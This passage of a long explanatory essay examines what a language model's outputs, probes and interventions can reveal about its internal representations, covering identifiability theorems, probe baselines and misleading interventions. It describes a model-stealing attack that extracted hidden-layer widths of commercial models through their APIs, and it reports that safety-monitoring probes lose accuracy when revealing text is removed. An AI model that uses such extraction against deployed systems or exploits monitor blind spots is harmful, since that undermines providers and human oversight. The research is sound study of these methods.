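Philosophers disagree about the last requirement even for people. Some think we have a kind of inner sense, while others, such as Peter Carruthers, hold that we know our own minds by the same kind of inference we use to understand other people's. Singh and colleagues say their argument concerns only the first view. Someone who accepts the second could count a model as introspective on much weaker evidence.

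For the strong definition, the argument is an instance of underdetermination, because two networks could give identical answers on every trial through different mechanisms. In one, a component computes that the activations are unusual and stores this as a separate state, which the answer depends on. In the other, thousands of features each recognize one unusual direction and directly make the answer "No" less likely. Only the first network has anything like a monitor, and no set of answers can show which network produced them.

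Their formal condition for privileged access needs a similar qualification. It requires a label to share little information with the input text but a lot with the activations. This is impossible for a fixed model without injections, because the text determines the activations and therefore the label. The condition makes sense only relative to an observer who does not have the model's weights. Injections satisfy it easily, since they cannot be inferred from the text.

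But behavior can support a claim that it cannot prove. Psychologists have found that two people can be equally accurate at a task but differ greatly in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. They treat this behavioral finding as evidence that monitoring is separate from performance. Singh and colleagues themselves list such a dissociation among the signs to look for in models.

Ferrara proposes another way to narrow the possibilities. If D measures how much an intervention shifts the model's ordinary output, the quantity of interest is

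m₀ = lim (D → 0) [P(yes | intervention, D) − P(yes | sham)].

A positive m₀ would mean that the model detects changes too small to affect what it writes, so it could not be inferring them from its own degraded output. Ferrara's models did not detect the changes, so there was nothing to analyze, but one could apply the method to larger models.

Singh and colleagues also ask for interventions that disrupt the reports selectively, and the 2026 circuit studies come close to providing them. Resetting the gates in Gemma cut detection by about three quarters. But when Macar and colleagues started the answer with a claim of detection and let the model name the concept, the same reset lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Most of the injected information was still available, but the model had largely stopped reporting that it detected anything.

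It is still unclear whether the gates monitor the model's processing. Many carriers that quiet a shared set of gates could count as either of the two imagined networks, depending on whether quiet gates are taken to represent an anomaly or only the absence of a "No". One test would be to record the gates while the model reads a prompt containing an emphatic statement that it is obsessed with sushi. If the gates go as quiet as they do for an injection, they probably respond to oddness in general. If they respond only to the injection, that would be better evidence of a process concerned with the model's own states than any pattern of answers so far.

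## What outputs can prove about internal structure

A researcher who already knows something about how a network computes its outputs can rule out many of the mechanisms that would otherwise fit those outputs. Several theorems show how much can be ruled out, though their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

### The width of the last layer

A language model computes its logits as z = W h, where h is the final activation vector for a prompt and W is the unembedding matrix. Suppose h has two numbers and the vocabulary has four tokens, with logits h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. Three prompts might give these values:

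| Prompt | h (hidden) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |
| C | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |

Someone who sees only the logits can work out that each of prompt C's four logits is half of A's plus 2.5 times B's. Four unrelated numbers would almost never be a weighted sum of A's and B's logits, but the logits for every further prompt will be, because all four depend on only two numbers. The observer can therefore infer that h has a width of 2.

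The number of independent logit vectors cannot exceed the width of h. The two are equal if W has full rank and the prompts produce activations that vary in every dimension. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on six open models and came within one of the true width for five. For GPT-2 Small they measured 757 instead of 768, because its final vectors effectively vary in only 757 dimensions. They also recovered the widths of five commercial OpenAI models, after reconstructing full sets of logits from the limited information the interface provided. OpenAI confirmed that all five were correct. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make this harder.

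The values in h stay hidden. For any invertible matrix A,

W h = (W A⁻¹)(A h),

so a model with activations A h and unembedding W A⁻¹ has exactly the same logits. In the example, let A add the second number to the first. Prompt A's activations become (3, 1), and the four logits become h₁ − h₂, h₂, h₁ and h₁ − 2h₂, which again gives (2, 1, 3, 1). No output can show which version is inside, so claims about what a single number in h stands for are out of reach. Knowing that the model is a transformer narrows the possibilities. Carlini and colleagues show that one could in principle determine W up to a rotation or reflection, though they have no efficient way to do it. They also see no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers.

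The ambiguity does not affect what linear probes can find. If a weighted sum of the numbers in h gives a property, a different weighted sum of the numbers in A h gives it too. If W has full rank, a weighted sum of the logits does as well. In that case, if a linear probe on h beats the model's outputs, the researchers must have used only some of the logits or combined them less well.

### Two models with equal probabilities

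The matrix A relates two descriptions of one model. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two separately trained models have final vectors of width M and give exactly the same probabilities for every input, a single invertible matrix must relate their final vectors, however different the rest of the two networks may be.

The proof is short. Let w_a be the row of W for token a. The softmax formula gives

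log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = (w_a − w_b) · h(x).

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Take M pairs of tokens and stack the differences w_a − w_b as the rows of a matrix D, with D′ for the second model. Then

D h(x) = D′ h′(x), so h′(x) = D′⁻¹ D h(x).

D and D′ do not depend on the input, so the same matrix works for every prompt. The proof requires both matrices to be invertible, which takes at least M + 1 tokens with sufficiently varied vectors. This is a mild condition, since GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most a few thousand.

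The theorem is a narrow exception to the rule that outputs don't determine a model's internal structure. It relates two models to each other but, as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out, it doesn't relate either one to the true factors behind the data. It also covers only the final vector, not the middle layers where researchers have found representations of game boards and street maps.

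### Why nearly equal is not enough

No two trained models assign exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the result can fail completely when the probabilities are only very close. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log p − log p′ weighted by p, where p and p′ are the first and second models' probabilities.

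A small version of their construction uses four labels and two-dimensional activations. Each model represents the labels as vectors of length ρ, evenly spaced around a circle. For any picture, the activation vector has length 1 and points in the direction of the correct label. The order around the circle is truck, car, ship, horse in the first model and truck, ship, car, horse in the second, so truck and ship are opposite each other in the first and at right angles in the second. Linear maps send opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map takes one model's vectors to the other's.

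With ρ = 3, both models give "truck" a 90.7% probability for a picture of a truck. They differ on the unlikely labels, such as "car", which gets 4.5% in one and 0.2% in the other. Raising ρ to 10 leaves the activations unchanged, but both models now give "truck" more than 99.99%, and the KL divergence falls from 0.13 to 0.0005. In Nielsen and colleagues' own simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity that runs from 0 to 1 never exceeded 0.001.

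Two image classifiers trained on the same ten classes showed a similar result. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses, though their errors on new images were nearly equal. However, the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, which is not small, so this is weaker support than it seems.

The information about internal arrangement is in the probabilities of unlikely answers, to which KL divergence gives almost no weight. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance based on how log-probabilities vary, which gives unlikely answers as much influence as likely ones, and prove that models close by this measure have similar final vectors. The guarantee is weak in practice because it is informative only if the distance is below 1/(2M), where M is the width, or about 0.0003 for a width of 1,600. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational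 Similarity* (2026) proves a related bound for differences between logits, and one for KL divergence if no probability falls below some floor τ. The KL bound grows with |log τ|/√τ, which is about 14,000 for a floor of one in a million.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Another approach makes strong assumptions about an agent's abilities but none about its architecture. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in an environment with finitely many states, where each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. It proves that if the agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone are enough to approximate those probabilities.

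Suppose a robot's attempts to open a jammed door succeed with a probability p that the researcher wants to know.

1. Give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It must try the door ten times and succeed either at most r times or more than r times. Its first move, left or right, commits it to one of them.
2. Record the first move.
3. Repeat for every r from 0 to 10, and find where the robot switches.

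If p = 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, so for r = 6 the robot should choose "more than". For r = 7, it should choose "at most", which has a 62% chance. An optimal robot switches at r = 7 only if p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts and a switch at r = 70, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704.

Real agents make mistakes. Let δ be the largest share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses on any goal, and let n be the depth of the goals, meaning the number of steps they require in sequence. The estimate p̂ then satisfies

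|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07. For p = 0.001, the bound is nearly 0.005, or nearly five times p, so even a capable agent need not have learned about rare events. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices place no useful bounds on the probabilities, so it need not have learned them at all.

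The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, acts deterministically and can reach every state from every other. It also needs δ to hold for every goal used in the procedure. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, yet a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is not competent across the whole set of goals, a different world model can fit the same behavior. For an agent that is optimal for a single reward, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much information the policy holds about the environment, which is only part of the total.

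*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several assumptions. The result still holds for agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half, and it needs only goals with two simple alternatives. It also holds when the agent cannot see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes attributes this to two features of the goals. They have no time limit, so the agent can move at random after its first move and still have the best possible chance of success. It only needs information about which alternative is more likely. The goals also refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without observing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without any information about the hidden probabilities.

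To choose well between the alternatives, the agent must have information about p, so the result follows largely from the assumption that the agent is competent. The theorem is still useful because researchers can measure competence from outside, but it establishes only that the policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues state that they do not prove the agent uses a world model to plan, and "world model" in their sense does not require an internal state that the agent uses as a model. Failure also does not show that a model is missing. An agent with good information and poor planning would violate the competence assumption, much as the taxi model took illegal turns despite its accurate map.

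### The same record, opposite choices

Richens and colleagues vary the goal and keep the environment fixed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what happens when the environment changes. They assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that it chooses whatever its internal causal model predicts will work best, and that this model is correct about the effects of every decision in the original environment.

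Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The patient's blood pressure, which has two possible levels, also affects the outcome. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The researchers construct two causal models that agree exactly on the original patients. The table gives the chance of a good outcome.

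| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would give the new patients treatment 1, and one with the second model would give them treatment 0. No one could tell from the original record which model the AI has. The models can differ because only 40% of the original patients had that blood pressure level naturally, and the record does not show what would happen to the others if a drug brought them to it.

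Behavior still narrows the possibilities. The AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 over treatment 0 could have been anything from −1 to 1, and the record limits it to between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. Ruling one out is easier if the new situation was already common in the original environment, and data from several environments can tighten the limits. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, an observer cannot rule out any decision.

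An AI's behavior cannot reveal some of its beliefs, even when its environment stays the same. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the same person would have had the same outcome as a member of another group. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, the AI's behavior only narrows its belief about the difference between those two outcomes to a range one point wide, so observers can never tell whether the AI considers its decision fair. They can, however, put limits on how much harm it expects to cause.

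These results are consistent with the theorem about general agents because, as Richens and colleagues explain, reaching new goals takes less knowledge than coping with new environments. An agent can plan perfectly from the probabilities of what happens next without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. It needs to know this only when someone intervenes on one of them.

### One skull, two networks

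Even a complete record of outputs may not show how a system is organized internally, as with the lookup table and the adding program. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with real networks, each of which takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its color. A single picture therefore shows a network's behavior on every possible input, and researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture.

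One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture by gradient descent, the usual method, and the two skulls look identical.

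The two networks differ greatly inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, whereas such changes in the trained network distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues chose their examples to show both networks at their best, but they have released the full set.

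The trained network might be just as orderly as the bred one if one looked at mixtures of neurons instead of single ones, which is the A h ambiguity again. To address this, Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how one describes the neurons. The bred network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, unlike the trained network's. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues does not rule out such a pair of networks, because it applies to networks that output probabilities over many tokens, and these output colors. It also does not cover earlier layers.

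Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that conventional training leaves large language models similarly disorganized, with separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. A network that learned a single picture, of a skull, is weak evidence for this. They also cite GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but answered 10 for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Separate mechanisms for adding could explain this error, but so could a single mechanism that is sensitive to wording. Such errors become rarer in larger models, but they could disappear entirely without the internal organization improving, since the skull network produced the right picture despite being disorganized.

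## When probes and interventions mislead

Researchers who judge a language model by its answers have to rule out shortcuts. Probes and interventions need the same scrutiny. A probe can predict a property from cues already in the input text. An intervention can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model never uses in a normal run.

### A map read from place names

In one of the best-known probing studies, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Llama-2 models and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear regressions on these activations to predict latitude and longitude. On held-out places, the probe on the largest model explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates (R² = 0.91). R² was 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York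 City.

A probe can predict the locations of places well even if the model has no internal map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might represent only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn from its labels where each country lies and put every place at its country's center. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was, so guessing scores 0.5. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for places in the omitted countries, which is still far better than guessing. When they left out boroughs of New York City, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433. They call the overall result weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own.

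Researchers tested whether a 7-billion-parameter language model uses one of its features for time. They found a neuron whose activity follows the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted. The experiment shows that the neuron can influence the dates the model predicts, but not that the model uses the coordinates that the other probes read.

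### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The names are another possible shortcut, because some of them give the location away. One entry in the data is "Iowa's Dallas County". In *How High Is 0.6?*, from October 2026, Pranjal Garg proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score a predictor can reach from a simple description of the input, without a language model. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers a share of it:

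share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For place names, the simple description is a count of every run of two to four characters. A predictor trained on these counts reaches an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. Garg cannot estimate the ceiling for facts like these and sets it to 1, so the probe on the largest model recovers

(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77.

For New York City, the same calculation gives (0.36 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.04, and the probe on the smallest model scores 0.22, which is below the floor. The model may still have a map of the city, but these scores aren't evidence that it does.

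| Claim | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello: black, white, empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello: mine, theirs, empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth: from number comparisons to Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
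| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The Othello floor comes from a predictor that uses who placed each disc and how long ago, but does not compute captures. It is more accurate than the linear probe for black and white, so that probe gives no evidence that the model tracks captures, although the probe for "mine" and "theirs" does. The negative result for black and white applies only to linear probes. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white recovered 45% of the headroom, after training on fewer positions than Li and colleagues used. Their original nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7%, which would be about 90% of the headroom above the same floor.

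How well wording alone can separate true statements from false ones depends on the test. A text predictor that uses only wording correctly classifies 97% to 99% of number comparisons, probably because a "larger than" statement that begins with a large number is usually true. But when trained on those comparisons, it does no better than chance on Spanish translations, where the published probes reach 97%. Wording cannot explain the probes' transfer, though the probability of the statements still might. The probes fail to transfer between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, which have opposite truth directions in the 13-billion-parameter model. In that model, a probe trained on "larger than" statements classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly, close to the text predictor's 0%.

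The claim about users remains undecided. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a predictor that uses only the text reaches 92% to 98%. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with assigned attributes, so the text revealed those attributes by design. The text predictor leaves only 2 to 8 points of possible improvement, so a difference of one or two points in either direction is a large share of it. Testing the claim would require conversations in which users do not reveal these attributes.

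Probes that monitor models for unwanted behavior have a similar weakness. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that removing the text that revealed the behavior lowered the probes' AUC by 0.08 to 0.38.

A falling probe score can also mislead, because it doesn't always mean the representation got worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for how much the studies' true effects differed. On noisier data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.34, but the highest achievable R² also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, because the true differences are harder to estimate from noisy results. The probe recovered almost the same share of the achievable R² in both cases (0.84 and 0.85).

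Each floor depends on how good its text predictor is, so a better predictor could lower any of the shares in the table. Scoring above the floor also does not show that the model uses what the probe decodes.

### Readable directions with little effect

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracks the gap between the information probes can decode and the information models use, at eight points in the training of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. After only 1,000 training steps, linear probes could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model (AUC of at least 0.99). Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured how far the correct answer's logit moved relative to its strongest rival. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within the range that random directions produced. Of the other five effects, four were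 harmful and only one was positive. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance.

The models did learn to express the variable. In the largest one, the AUC of its answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training, so it must have used the variable, or something correlated with it, in a way that pushing along the probe's direction did not affect. Xun takes the null results as evidence that a direction that is good for reading a variable may not be good for steering it, but does not conclude that steering is impossible.

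The edit may have been too small. The main measure adds a vector of length one, but the activations' own component along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times, so the same edit became relatively weaker. Xun reports that stronger edits within the tested range made no difference. The probes were also nearly perfect so early in training that the variable may be predictable from the prompts' wording, which could be checked with a baseline that uses only the text.

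Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly and used a second network to split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched a truth probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give less than one.

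Removing features that were high in both rankings changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap between the first two groups was smaller when the researchers selected features on half of the data and tested them on the other half (12.2% and 8.5%, compared with 1.0% for random features).

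Part of the gap arises because Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. A feature can also match the probe's direction but rarely be active, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. When the researchers also took activity into account, removing the features that contributed most to the probe's score changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the closest matches in direction. The probe does pick up features that the model uses, but its weights alone are a poor way to identify them.

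### A grid that the model encodes but does not use

A model can also build a representation while reading a prompt and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a grid and gave models the words in the order of a random walk across it. As the walk got longer, the activations for neighboring words became more alike, until the arrangement of the activations resembled the grid.

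The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the model to apply it to a new word. On a 4×4 grid, open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters were right only about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so those models could work out the rule. The activations for the same words also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if it plays no causal role in the response. Their evidence that the grid representation is inert is indirect, because it comes from wrong answers and a weaker encoding, not from editing the encoded grid. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

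A different prompt can get a model to use the grid. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, examples and answer, and with the words in different places. Accuracy rose for all three Qwen3 models on all five layouts tested. Probes that predict which words are neighbors did about equally well with and without the demonstrations, so the models had not learned the grid any better.

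When Matsutani and colleagues erased the grid from the activations, the probability of the correct answer fell more, relative to erasing random directions, if the prompt included demonstrations. They describe the use of the grid as still partial and attribute some of the improvement to shortcuts such as ruling out candidate words. Lepori and colleagues had tried adding up to three demonstrations, with every word in the same place each time, and the models still did poorly. The failure therefore depended partly on the prompt, which there was no reason to expect from the probe scores.

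### Interventions that create unnatural states

Erasing or replacing activations can put a network into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a network's activations for one class always lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both within this range. But combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the range because it is about 1.41 from (0, 0). Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention move the activations of real models away from their normal range.

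This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if it activates a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs and happens to produce the expected answer. The researcher would then take the success as evidence of a mechanism the model does not use on normal inputs.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into four language models to detect when an intervention relied on one. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". After each successful intervention, they switched the hidden pathways off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded for the wrong reason.

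Checking that edited activations are close to normal ones can fail as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures were worse than chance at detecting edits that worked through a hidden pathway (AUC 0.21 to 0.46), because those edits tended to be closer to normal activations than the others. Methods that search for an effective edit were especially prone to using hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained one of these methods on models with the more visible kinds of hidden pathway, 81% to 100% of its successful edits on this task relied mostly on those pathways.

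A better check restricts later neurons to the range of values they take in normal runs and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. It detected hidden pathways well (AUC 0.82 to 1.00), except when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions failed this check. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% failed in one setting, where the search was designed to avoid the direction the model normally uses. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring, but the check could have missed pathways that involve only unusual combinations of normal values.

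An intervention is most likely to succeed by accident when the experiment has only two possible outcomes, such as "he" and "she". The Othello edits had to produce a whole set of legal moves, and the taxi edits had to produce the correct turn for a chosen intersection. A hidden pathway is therefore a much less plausible explanation for those results, though nobody has run this check on them.

### The case for behavior

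In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that prompting deserves more credit. They compare it to behavioral science and count both text and token probabilities as behavior. They use three levels of explanation from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system does and why, which steps it follows, and how its parts carry out those steps. Prompting is best suited to the first level and internal methods to the third, while both can contribute to the second.

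Holtzman and Tan give the example of a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Models do well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common online, and much worse with others. Even without access to activations, this pattern suggests where the ability came from and is evidence against a fully general procedure. Holtzman and Tan also regard sensitivity to wording as useful data about what influences a model. They grant that internal methods are better for recovering an exact algorithm, for studying processing below the level of words, and for small models that researchers can trace completely.

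Defenders of prompting claim that internal methods have mostly confirmed hypotheses that researchers already had. Work on addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a counterexample. It found that the model estimates the size of a sum separately from the last digit, and nothing in the model's answers or its explanation suggested this. The defenders' best examples of discovery through prompting, such as the finding that models solve more problems when they write out their steps, concern what models can do, so they are less helpful for deciding what a model represents.

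Friedman and Duede (2026) go further in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, arguing that researchers need behavioral evidence to tell which mental state a probe has found. If a probe finds an internal state that tracks whether a claim is true and influences the output, that state could be a belief, or it could be what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled for some practical purpose. For example, an event planner may accept that it will rain, and rent a tent, without believing it will. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across contexts, whereas acceptance also changes with the stakes. A probe trained on true and false sentences cannot distinguish the two, so researchers need to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

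This is a good objection to relying on a probe alone. It is weaker against internal methods in general, because researchers can also read and edit activations while they vary the stakes. The behavioral test has limits too. Smolin and Wilder came close to running it when they asked for decisions with different payoffs, and a single degree of belief predicted most of the capable models' choices. That looks more like belief than acceptance, but the choices could have come from one internal state or from several that happened to agree.

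Friedman and Duede quote the opposite view from Goldstein and Levinstein, who hold that behavioral evidence about language models is limited while internal access to them is perfect. Researchers with perfect access to a network's numbers still have to learn what the numbers mean, usually by changing some of them and observing the output. Editing a disc in Othello-GPT was informative because the predicted moves changed. Such experiments need behavior as well as access. Varying the context alone cannot replace them, because different mechanisms can give the same answers in every context.

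The two kinds of evidence can work together, as in an example that Friedman and Duede take from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish sense objects through distortions in their own electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish with signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realized that such signals mainly come from other fish, while prey produce signals in a small area. They then experimented with these narrower signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Watching the fish hunt had shown them which signals to try, but it had not revealed the filter.
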